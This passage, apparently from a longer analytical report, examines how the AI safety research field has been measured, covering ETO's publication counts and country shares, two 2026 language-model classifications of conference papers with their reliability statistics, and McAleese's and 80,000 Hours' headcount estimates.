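Subtracting the American, Chinese and European articles from the total for 2017 to 2022 leaves at least 8,700 from other countries or from no known country. The same calculation for 2018 to 2023 leaves at least 18,000. Other countries are unlikely to have doubled their output when the period moved by only one year, so many of the extra articles probably had no country attached. The American share of the combined total for the United States, China and Europe fell from 56% to 50%, a much smaller drop than the one from 40% to 30% in the American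 share of all articles.

The current page shows a similar gap. Its ten leading countries have 31,796 safety articles in total, counting joint papers more than once, so at least 24,000 of the 56,000 come from other countries or have no country listed. Filling that gap would take 26 more countries that each published as much as Japan, which is tenth with 931 articles. The ten leading countries in AI research as a whole account for up to 69% of all AI articles, compared with at most 57% in safety, so safety articles seem to lack a country more often than other AI articles do.

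Gaps in the databases make this plausible. ETO has no country for 28% of the distinct organisations in its corpus, and its sources list no authors for 21% of the articles. Jahn found in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex* that a growing number of OpenAlex records had author names but no affiliations. *Frontlines and faultlines* (2026) found that more than 60% of OpenAlex works from each year between 2000 and 2005 had no country information. Those figures cover every discipline and older papers, so the rate for recent AI research may be quite different.

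Preprints could explain why safety research more often lacks affiliation data. Much of it appears on arXiv, and COMET (2026), a research metadata project, reports that it produced the first open affiliation data for all papers on arXiv as of December 2025. If recent American preprints are especially likely to lack affiliations, ETO's figure of 66% also understates American growth.

The number of American articles fell from about 13,500 for 2018–2023 to 11,829 for 2019–2024. Missing affiliations on new articles cannot explain the fall, because replacing 2018 with 2024, a year of much higher American output, should have raised the number. If American output grew steadily at the rate on the current page, the current data would contain about 10,700 American safety articles for 2018–2023, about a fifth fewer than ETO reported for those years in 2025. The same method gives about 5,000 articles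 for China, close to the earlier 5,400.

ETO must therefore have changed how it treated articles it had already counted as American. In December 2024, the corpus drew on six databases, including Clarivate's Web of Science, but the current list has five and omits Web of Science. In October 2025, ETO updated its data sources and the model that matches the names on papers to organisations. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, which introduced the figures for 2019 to 2024, describes the new affiliation data as more accurate.

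That description suggests that ETO had previously wrongly linked some foreign articles to American organisations. But losing Web of Science may also have removed correct American affiliations, or some of the articles themselves. ETO has not published old and new figures for the same years, which would help separate these effects. ETO's *Documentation* for a related dataset acknowledges that some publications still have no country and others may have the wrong one.

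The ranking of organisations also changed sharply. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford led in the 2025 update, and Tsinghua was the only non-US organisation in the top ten. On the current page, Carnegie Mellon leads with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Google is not among the top six. A change in how ETO matches names could explain Google's fall, since one more year of publications could hardly move it that far. For instance, the corpus does not combine "Google Research" and "Google Cloud" under one parent company, so better identification of separate units might lower Google's own total.

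The drop from 40% to 30% therefore seems to come mostly from an increase in articles with no country recorded, and partly from real growth abroad. ETO's revision of the data probably caused much of the later drop to 21%. The United States published the most safety articles in all three releases, and comparing percentages across releases greatly exaggerates the decline in its share.

### Work outside the corpus

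ETO counts an article as English-language if it has an English title or abstract, so a paper written in Chinese can qualify. But many Chinese papers appear only in journals that the corpus does not cover. Earlier versions covered more of these papers, until ETO and many other organisations outside China lost access to the data. China's count of 6,772 is therefore probably too low by an unknown amount.

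The classifier also has little information about some of the articles it does cover. About half of all articles in the corpus have no abstract, although recent AI papers usually have one. Without an abstract, the classifier may have to rely on the title and details such as the date and place of publication.

New articles take time to reach the databases, and ETO says the most recent two years in the corpus may be substantially incomplete. The Almanac stops at 2024, which reduces the problem, but any articles still missing from that year would lower the growth figures, because ETO measures growth between the first and last years of each period.

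ETO believes its sources contain most published English-language research, but it cannot estimate how much work organisations never publish. Companies and armed forces may keep their research secret or never write it up. If an AI company tests a model for dangerous behaviour and keeps the results to itself, that work adds nothing to the count, however many people did it.

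## Two 2026 counts in which language models read conference papers

ETO's classifier relies on rules that its developers wrote in 2023. A language model can apply a written definition to each paper, so it may recognise safety papers that use newer vocabulary. Two projects used this method in 2026 to count safety papers at large AI conferences. The AI Safety Research Tracker, a public website and dataset, covers three machine-learning conferences, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* presents its main results. Silva and Oduro covered ten conferences, including those three. In both counts, the share of safety papers rose from under 1% in 2020 to about 6% in 2025.

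### The AI Safety Research Tracker

The tracker covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. Its developers gave each title and abstract to the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash, which assigned the paper to one of four classes: AI safety, meaning misalignment and other risks from the most capable systems; ethics and fairness; general capabilities; and a combined class for truthfulness, reliability and explainability. The model classed 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety.

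| Year | Safety papers | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The increase from 744 to 999 understates the growth in 2026, because that year's figure leaves out NeurIPS, the largest of the three conferences. According to Silva and Oduro's data, ICLR and ICML accepted 7,033 papers in 2025. The tracker's developers found similar safety shares at all three conferences, so about 430 of those papers were probably on safety. On that estimate, the number of safety papers at ICLR and ICML more than doubled in a year, largely because the two conferences accepted 70% more papers overall.

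The tracker's main result is a 25-fold rise in safety's share of papers since 2019, but it counted only nine safety papers that year. If the model missed six others, the true rise was 15-fold. Measured from 2020, the reported rise was 12-fold. The jump from 101 safety papers in 2023 to 370 in 2024 is much too large for a few misclassified papers to explain.

The model also scored each safety paper on a seven-point rubric for how centrally it addresses safety. The scoring came after the classification, so a paper with a low score still seems to count towards the 2,328. The write-up gives no totals by score, so readers can't tell how many of the papers are mainly about safety. The rubric also doesn't measure how much a paper matters for existential risk. The developers would like a score for that, but they found language models poor at judging it and noted that people sometimes disagree about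 it too. They warn that the count may include narrow papers with only a vague connection to realistic risks.

They also describe the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes as inherently fuzzy. They revised the prompt until the classification seemed fair by their own criteria, and published it with the model's reasoning. But the write-up reports no error rates, from either human readers or a second model. Anyone can check the 2,328 papers classified as safety, but finding safety papers the model missed would mean searching the other 53,466.

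### A broad screen and a narrower check

Silva and Oduro did more to test their labels. Their count was part of an argument that AI safety neglects harm to Black people. They collected main-track papers from 2020 to 2025 and kept 69,290 after dropping 54 without a usable abstract. About three-quarters came from four machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), 21% from three language-processing conferences, and 2.5% from three conferences on ethics and society.

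In the first stage, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro told it to choose ethics or safety when unsure, because the second stage could remove irrelevant papers but not recover ones the first had dropped. This screen selected 5,202 ethics papers and 3,172 safety papers.

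In the second stage, a later version of the model reread these papers with a prompt of about 4,100 words, which included worked examples of borderline cases. It classified safety or ethics as a side note, one of several equal goals or the primary goal of each paper. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers in the side-note category, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. The model could also flag a paper as misclassified in the first stage. Silva and Oduro recorded these flags but did not move the papers, so an ethics paper that the first stage had labelled as safety could remain in the safety count.

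The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Their share of all papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. The number of ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 but stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, because the conferences were growing at a similar rate. Safety overtook ethics in 2025 by only 69 papers across all ten conferences, but the machine-learning and language-processing conferences had 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers. The three ethics conferences published 63 safety papers in six years.

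None of the 2,182 safety abstracts names Black or African-diaspora communities, and only eight mention race. The definitions make this result more likely because they class most work on social bias as ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this, and they also examined the words used in each abstract, regardless of its class. Of 254 papers focused on race, three described racial harm in safety vocabulary.

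### The check's effect on growth

The 13-fold rise depends heavily on the second stage. Silva and Oduro report that safety's share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower after the check than after the screen in every year, and argue that the trend therefore isn't an artefact of the inclusive screen. The steady gap shows that safety's share rose either way, but subtracting the same number of points from a small early share and a larger later one makes the growth rate much higher.

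The overall totals imply an average gap of about 1.4 points. If the gap was that size in both 2020 and 2025, the screened share rose only fourfold, from about 1.9% to 7.8%. The check would have removed about three-quarters of the safety papers that the screen selected from 2020, but less than a fifth of those from 2025.

Silva and Oduro take this to mean that safety papers became more focused on safety as the field grew. That may be right, since many early papers could have mentioned safety only in passing. But Silva and Oduro's definition comes from recent research agendas and company safety frameworks. The model may have been more likely to identify safety as a main aim in papers that used the same language, and so have missed it in some older ones.

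### Kappa, AC1 and the reliability of the check

To test the labels, Silva and Oduro repeated both stages on samples of papers with Gemma 4 26B A4B, a model from Google. For the screen, they took 100 papers from each of the four classes and weighted the results to match the full collection. The two models agreed on whether to keep or drop 98% of papers. But about 88% of papers have little to do with safety or ethics, so two models that each kept 12% at random would still agree 79% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

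kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The screen's kappa was 0.89, on a scale where 0 means the models agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 means they always agree.

For the main-aim check, the models agreed on 85% of papers, but kappa was only 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.61). The study's own model passed 77% of the papers, and the published figures fit a pass rate of about 91% for Gemma. At those rates, the models would both pass a paper by chance 70% of the time and both reject it 2% of the time, so chance agreement is 72% and kappa is (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.46.

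Kappa can be very low when nearly everything belongs to one category, even if the raters rarely disagree. In an example from *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three raters classified 57 medical trials by whether they had randomised individuals or whole communities. Almost all had randomised individuals. The raters agreed 84% of the time, but their kappa was 0.04.

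Silva and Oduro therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories and an average pass rate of p, its estimate is 2p(1 − p), which cannot exceed 50%. In the medical example, AC1 was 0.88. For the main-aim check, p is about 0.84 and chance agreement about 27%, so AC1 is (0.85 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.79.

AC1 makes the check look more reliable than it probably is, although Zec and colleagues suggest that AC1 may always be the better choice. If Gemma had passed every paper, it would have agreed with the study's model 77% of the time, giving a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.71. The check's AC1 of 0.79 is only slightly higher. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the usual scale for kappa, on which 0.61 to 0.80 counts as substantial agreement, is inappropriate for AC1 and that the two measures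 cannot be compared.

The low kappa reflects a real difference between the models. If Gemma passed 91% of the papers, it rejected well under half of those that the study's model rejected. Using Gemma for the check would have kept more papers in the count. If many of the extra papers were early safety papers, growth would have looked slower.

Human review gives some reason to trust the stricter model. One of the two authors read the title and abstract of every paper on which the models disagreed, and sided with the study's model in 29 of 34 disagreements about the main aim but only 12 of 30 about the screen. In the other 18, the study's model had kept papers it should have dropped, such as ones about bias in the statistical sense. Silva and Oduro had designed the screen to err in this direction. The 34 disagreements included both ethics and safety papers, so they are weak evidence about safety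 papers alone. The author didn't check papers on which the models agreed, so the review could not find mistakes that both had made.

### What the safety papers are about

Both projects assigned each safety paper to a main subdomain. Interpretability, the study of how a model represents information and reaches its answers, was the largest in both. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Scalable oversight means supervising systems whose work is too difficult or extensive for people to check directly.

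| Subdomain | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | no such subdomain | 91 (4%) |
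| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2%) | 11 (1%) |
| Monitoring | 53 (2%) | 18 (1%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1%) | 14 (1%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1%) | 37 (2%) |
| Control | 9 (under 1%) | 2 (under 1%) |
| All other subdomains | 89 (4%) | 64 (3%) |

The tracker has more than twice as many papers on adversarial robustness, even though it covers fewer conferences. Adversarial robustness and red-teaming together make up 25% of each collection, so the models may have divided similar papers differently between the two categories.

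The two projects also disagree about the early years. In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Silva and Oduro put 19 of their 34 safety papers from 2020 (56%) under interpretability and the related topic of monitoring. Two likely reasons for the difference are that they class the robustness of narrow vision models as reliability and that they counted so few papers for that year.

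By 2025, interpretability and monitoring had fallen to about a third of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted, as work on attacking and constraining language models grew. Agent foundations, which studies the theory of goal-directed systems, fell from 18% in 2020 to under 1% in 2025. The number of agent foundations papers did not fall, since the 2020 share was six papers and the 2025 share corresponds to about eight.

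Silva and Oduro describe research on catastrophic risk as almost absent. They count 28 papers, or 1.3% of their total, on control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. The tracker has 101 papers in the same four subdomains, or 4.3% of its total. Its 2026 papers may explain part of the difference, since several of these topics are new. The figure of 28 is also a narrow measure of interest in catastrophic risk, because people working on interpretability or safeguards may have the same risks in mind.

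### Comparison with a wider definition

Silva and Oduro matched titles and found 4,317 papers that were also in Roytburg and Miller's collection. Their screen accepted only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers, and they attribute this low agreement to the other pair's broader definition of safety.

They suggest that readers who prefer a broader definition add the reliability class to safety. Doing so would raise the 27% to 58%, so the treatment of reliability explains much, but not all, of the gap. Silva and Oduro compared explainability papers separately. The screen put 45% of them in reliability, 19% in safety, and 18% each in ethics and general machine learning.

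The screen accepted more than 95% of the shared papers from the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES as ethics or safety, but only 37% of those from NeurIPS. Roytburg and Miller's keywords selected an unusually large number of papers from NeurIPS, so some of the disagreement there may come from irrelevant papers that their language model failed to remove.

### How far the two 2026 counts confirm each other

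The tracker and Silva and Oduro's count agree closely on safety's share of papers in each year.

| Year | Tracker: share | Silva and Oduro: safety papers | Silva and Oduro: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 0.8%* | 126* | 0.7%* |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2020–2025 | 3.2%* | 2,182 | 3.1% |

*\* Calculated from the published totals.*

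This comparison is slightly inexact because Silva and Oduro's shares cover all ten conferences, and they show safety papers by conference only in a chart. But the two projects' collections overlap heavily. For NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together, they have the same number of papers in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and differ by one in 2024. The tracker has 298 more papers in 2021 and 70 fewer in 2025.

Both projects also use four classes with nearly the same names and contents, and all 17 of the tracker's safety subdomains appear among Silva and Oduro's 19. Both gave DeepSeek models only the titles and abstracts. If the definition or the models wrongly excluded too many older papers, both counts would exaggerate growth in the same way. Still, because the counts agree, the trend is unlikely to come from a data-collection mistake or a quirk of one prompt.

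Using models from different companies would help, but perhaps only a little. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had guessed. Models from the same company shared more errors, but more accurate models also tended to share errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

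In another test, which is closer to sorting abstracts, Kim and colleagues asked 20 models to rate how well CVs matched job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Gemma's agreement with DeepSeek is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent human readers would be. A better test would be to compare the models' labels with human labels for a random sample of papers, including ones on which the models agree.

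### Safety work outside the main conferences

Silva and Oduro's count, like the tracker's, leaves out workshop papers, preprints that no conference accepted, and blog posts. It also excludes dataset and benchmark tracks, although researchers often present new safety tests as benchmarks.

These exclusions probably matter most for the smallest subdomains. The tracker has nine papers on control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were working against its operators. It has five on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a fault so they can study it. These counts may reflect where people publish this work more than how much of it exists.

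*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database built mainly from arXiv papers. Its author asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to find safety papers and existing lists of them. This produced about 350 papers. The author then collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of the 350, and Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it classified with confidence as AI safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers, nearly twice as many as Silva and Oduro counted.

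The database uses a different definition of safety and extends into 2026, so the gap doesn't measure how many papers the conference counts miss. The author thinks most of the 4,000 are not substantive, and warns that the selection favours work connected to the original 350. The selection also misses work rarely cited in formal papers. At publication, the database contained nothing from the online journal Distill and very few blog posts.

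## The hand-kept list of organisations and its 600 full-time researchers

Paper counts miss researchers who write only on blogs, but a hand-kept list can include them. The figure of 600 technical researchers comes from a list by Stephen McAleese, who made a first version in 2022 and a new one in 2025. He calls his final number for each organisation an "intuitive guess".

### The 2022 estimate

McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster. This definition is much narrower than ETO's and mostly excludes research on biased algorithms or self-driving car safety. McAleese counted engineers and analysts as researchers and gave the estimates in full-time equivalents.

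The technical list had 21 named organisations, each with a best estimate, a 95% range and a confidence rating. McAleese's most trusted source was web pages that named an organisation's researchers, followed by what people who worked there told him, then the number of different authors on its safety publications, and then LinkedIn. His estimate for Redwood Research, a small non-profit, was 12 researchers, with high confidence. His estimate for Anthropic was 15, with low confidence and a range of 5 to 40.

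The largest entry was "Other", with 80 people. In an earlier draft, McAleese had counted authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, but a reader pointed out that several of the most prominent were already counted under their employers. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted there over about six months and kept those who worked at none of the listed organisations. They included independent researchers, graduate students and people on training programmes.

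The estimates added up to 277 technical researchers, which McAleese rounded to 300. The range of 99 to 558 comes from adding up all the lower bounds and all the upper bounds separately, so it would be right only if every estimate erred in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 200 to 375. Neither range accounts for organisations that McAleese missed.

The non-technical total was 86, rounded to 100, and was less certain. One reader of an early version argued for about 55. McAleese then removed two organisations that seemed to have no full-time researchers and cut the count for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute, from 10 researchers to 4.

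### The 2025 list

McAleese published the new list in September 2025 as *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. It lists 604 FTEs at 67 active technical organisations and 500 more at 49 non-technical ones. McAleese found organisations through Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites to estimate staff numbers. Unlike the 2022 list, the new one gives no ranges or confidence ratings.

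| Technical organisation | Type | FTEs, 2022 list | FTEs, 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | – | 50 |
| Anthropic | AI company | 15 | 40 |
| METR | Non-profit evaluator | – | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | AI company | 20 | 30 |
| Apart Research | Non-profit | 4 | 30 |
| Goodfire | Interpretability company | – | 29 |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | University | – | 20 |
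| OpenAI | AI company | 20 | 15 |
| David Krueger's group | University | 7 | 15 |
| David Bau's interpretability group | University | – | 12 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | University | 25 | 10 |
| Redwood Research | Non-profit | 12 | 10 |
| Yaodong Yang's group, Peking University | University | – | 10 |
| Stephen Byrnes | Individual | – | 1 |

The ten largest entries account for nearly half of the 604 FTEs, and more than half of the entries have five or fewer. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together have 90, or 15%. University groups have about 130. The published rows add up to 629 because they include 25 people at three groups that closed in 2024. One of these was the technical team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which now appears on the non-technical list as an advocacy organisation. Without the three groups, the rows name 66 organisations rather than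 67.

The largest non-technical entries are the European AI Office with 50 people and the Centre for the Governance of AI with 40. Going from 100 people to 500 in three years would mean growth of about 71% a year, but the scope of the list also changed. The Leverhulme Centre's count rose from 4 to 25, and a staff member commented that perhaps a quarter of the 25 do work specifically relevant to governing very advanced AI. The list now also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which both existed in 2022.

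McAleese fitted a straight line to the years since 2010 and gives the non-technical growth rate as about 30% a year. But a straight line adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth falls over time instead of staying at 30%. McAleese also found that the number of Google Scholar profiles with the label "AI governance" rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300. That supports rapid growth, although anyone can add the label.

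### What readers objected to

Readers of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* were surprised by the low numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. McAleese had estimated them from the companies' research agendas and publications, counting only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gives a 2026 figure of 119 for Anthropic, using a wider definition of safety work.

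McAleese agreed that the company figures could be too low and that the method leaves out staff who work on safety only some of the time. If 200 engineers outside a large company's safety team each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would contribute 20 FTEs, more than the list gives for all of OpenAI.

The same problem affects universities. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI argued that McAleese had really counted people at AI safety organisations. Many academics work on safety, some almost exclusively, without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. The researcher also noted that Chinese groups were missing and put the center's technical staff at about 18, not 10. McAleese accepted that the total was a proxy for the size of the field and considered adding an "Other" entry. The published 2025 list has no such entry, although "Other" made up 29%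 of the technical total in 2022.

One error made the total too high: the list included Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. A reader asked whether one row was for the core team and the other for volunteers, but McAleese said it was a mistake and replaced both with a single row of 30. The published total of active staff fell from 620 to 604, a drop of 16 rather than 20 because the original rows had added up to four more than the printed total.

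These corrections mostly point to an undercount. But a guess based on a safety organisation's team page may include people who raise money or run events. The entries for training programmes are particularly hard to interpret. MATS, which pairs trainees with experienced researchers, is listed with 20 FTEs, but the list doesn't show whether these are staff, trainees or both.

### How much of the increase is better coverage

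The totals of 300 in 2022 and 604 in 2025 imply growth of 26% a year, or 30% using the unrounded 2022 total of 277. Part of the increase comes from groups that already existed in 2022 but were not on the first list.

| | FTEs, 2022 list | FTEs, 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| 17 groups on both lists and still active | 167 | 223 |
| 20 groups that existed by 2022 but were not on the first list | – | 143 |
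| Groups founded in 2023 or later and not on the first list | – | 238 |
| "Other" | 80 | – |
| Groups that had closed or left the list by 2025 | 30 | – |
| Total | 277 | 604 |

*Calculated from the two technical lists and the founding years on the second. Vincent Conitzer's group is treated as the Carnegie Mellon laboratory on the first list.*

The 17 groups on both lists grew by only 10% a year. Anthropic and Apart Research account for 51 of the 56 extra people, so the other 15 barely grew in total. Some of the changes at individual groups may be corrections to earlier estimates. For example, the Center for Human-Compatible AI fell from 25 to 10, while a figure from one of its own researchers lies between the two.

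The 20 groups missing from the first list make the growth rate uncertain. If they were already at their present size in 2022, and none of their members were counted in "Other", the 2022 total would have been 420 and growth only 13% a year. That rate is probably too low, because some of these groups must have grown since, and "Other" included people on programmes such as MATS. But the 2025 list has hardly any independent researchers, and adding 80 people for them would raise growth since 2022 to 35% a year. The two lists are therefore compatible with anything from slow growth to a doubling in just over two years.

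Most of the clearly real growth comes from new organisations. Groups founded since 2022 have 238 FTEs, including 110 at the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Goodfire.

### Back-casting and the growth rate of 21%

McAleese's own figure of 21% a year comes from an exponential curve fitted to yearly totals from 2010 to 2025. Nobody recorded those totals at the time, so McAleese estimated them from each organisation's current staff and founding year. This method, known as back-casting, requires an assumption about how organisations grow.

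In 2022, McAleese assumed that each organisation's staff had grown linearly from zero in its founding year. In 2025, he assumed that each organisation had had its 2025 number of staff every year since its founding. An organisation that started in 2015 and has 10 staff in 2025 would have the following history under each rule.

| Rule | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 | Growth, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
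| Straight line from zero (2022) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15% a year |
| Present staff in every year (2025) | 10 | 10 | 10 | None |

Under the 2025 rule, no organisation's headcount grows, so the estimated total can rise only when new organisations appear. The rule also makes the early field look too large. The estimate for 2010 includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind, which was founded that year, and they make up more than half of the total.

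Applying both rules to the 2025 list shows how much depends on the choice.

| Year | Present staff in every year | Straight line from zero | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 22 | At most 30, from a reader's memory |
| 2020 | 154 | 70 | About 50, from a Vox article |
| 2022 | 386 | 132 | 277, from McAleese's first list |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 | – |

*The first two columns are calculated from the staff numbers and founding years on the 2025 list, with closed groups leaving in 2024.*

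The reader who remembered 2015 was thinking of people working on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that the new figure for that year was too high and blamed the assumption that staff numbers had stayed constant. Assuming that they grew linearly from zero isn't reliable either. It gives groups founded in 2022 no staff that year, although McAleese had counted 10 people at each of three such groups at the time. He noted that it also works badly for organisations that grow quickly and then stop growing.

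The estimated growth rate depends heavily on the method, and also on the period. From 2022 to 2025, it is 16% a year under the 2025 rule, 66% with the straight line and 26% from the published totals. Under the 2025 rule, the field hardly grew between 2010 and 2015, then grew by about 31% a year from 2020 to 2025. A single curve fitted to all fifteen years gives 21% a year, which is a poor guide to recent growth because it averages the slow and fast periods.

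In 2022, McAleese estimated growth of 28% a year. The newer estimate is 21%, but the two figures use different rules and cover different periods, so the drop is not evidence of a slowdown. The older model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the new total of 604, mainly because its fitted curve stood at only about 230 in 2022, when the published figure was 300. Growth of 28% a year from 300 would have given 629, which is close to the new total.

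One reader compared the 21% with growth of perhaps 30–40% a year among people working to make AI more capable, and concluded that safety was growing more slowly. That may be true, but back-casting alone could produce a gap of this size. The two lists avoid this problem because each records an estimate for its own year. If McAleese or someone else made a new list every year with the same rules, nobody would need to guess past staff numbers.

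### Does the list miss a third to a half of the field?

Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years always seemed to go up in later analyses. The 2022 analysis counted fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, and the 2025 analysis counted more than 100 for the same year. The reader suggested that McAleese keeps discovering people who had already worked on safety for years. If so, the 2025 figure must also omit people whom a later list will add. Based on past revisions, the reader thought the true number was probably 50% to 100% higher, which would mean about 900 to 1,200 technical researchers.

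McAleese replied that the new list covers more organisations and that the new back-casting rule raises the estimates for the early years. The rule explains the whole revision for 2016. With either list, the straight-line rule gives about 25 researchers for that year and the 2025 rule gives about 110. The revision is therefore no evidence of how many people McAleese had missed.

The 20 groups missing from the first list are better evidence. Their 143 FTEs equal about half of the original 277, before allowing for growth since 2022 or for members already counted in "Other". If the 2025 list is missing organisations at a similar rate, the true total is at most about 900, the bottom of the reader's range. This estimate covers only the kind of group that McAleese later found, so academics outside any safety organisation and company staff who work on safety part of the time would add to it.

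### The 80,000 Hours estimates

80,000 Hours made its own estimate soon after McAleese's first one. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) put the number at around 400 FTEs, with a 90% range of 200 to 1,000. About three-quarters worked on technical safety, and the rest on governance, strategy and advocacy. Hilton estimated that another 800 people worked in complementary roles, but was very uncertain about this figure.

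The figure of 400 combines three estimates. The first used AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field. The second was Hilton's adaptation of an estimate by Gavin Leech, which included a share of academic research in computer science. Hilton added relevant academic work in other subjects. The third was McAleese's 2022 list with slightly different categories.

| Basis of the estimate | Technical FTEs (90% range) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% range) |
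|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Leech's estimate, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's list, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |
| Geometric mean (calculated) | 312 | 107 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. One unusually high number raises it less than it raises the ordinary average, which would be 348 for the technical estimates.

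Hilton's total matches McAleese's rounded total of 400, but this is weak confirmation because McAleese's list was one of Hilton's three inputs. A reader of McAleese's first list found that AI Watch, another input, lacked Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center, Apart Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The estimate based on Leech's work is the most informative of the three because it tries to include academics whom a list of safety organisations would miss. Its technical figure is more than twice McAleese's, but its range is wide enough to include nearly all of his.

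Hilton spent about two days on the estimate and doubted that more work would change anyone's decisions. Until December 2022, 80,000 Hours published a figure of 300. Hilton said the change to 400 reflected a better estimate rather than growth.

80,000 Hours now gives a much higher figure. Its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks, though not all of them focus on AI systems that might seek power. It explains why McAleese's 1,100 may be too low, but not how it reached its own figure. It also gives 300 as its estimate for 2022, without mentioning the later correction to 400. Going from 300 to a few thousand would be very fast growth, but the new figure appears to cover a wider range of work, and the old one had already proved too low.

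Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in an online comment that the organisation had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, but that they had not been published. He was fairly confident, from knowing the organisations in the field, that thousands of people rather than tens of thousands work on misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. This is well above McAleese's 604, but Todd was counting people, who may not all work full-time. In 2022, he had used a figure of 300 technical researchers, which he thought was more likely to be too high than too low.

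The estimates of a few thousand people and 1,100 FTEs could both be roughly right. Suppose that 1,000 people work full-time at safety organisations, and another 2,000 at universities and companies spend a quarter of their time on safety. That makes 3,000 people but only 1,500 FTEs. However, no one has published a method for the higher figure, so for now it is an informed opinion.

### Fellowships and the lack of a 2026 headcount

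The number of people in training has grown much larger than the number on either of McAleese's lists. In research fellowships, which often last a few months, newcomers work on a safety project with a mentor. A spring 2026 overview of hiring in the field projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish such fellowships that year, three to four times the number of technical FTEs on the 2025 list. It projected that the number finishing governance fellowships would be in the mid-hundreds. MATS, now one of the best-known programmes, had about 31 fellows in the summer of 2022.

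A fellow is not equivalent to a researcher employed for a full year. If the average fellowship were full-time and lasted three months, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would amount to 500 to 625 full-time equivalents. That would still be about as many as at all the technical organisations on McAleese's list combined. Some people may also complete more than one programme and be counted more than once.

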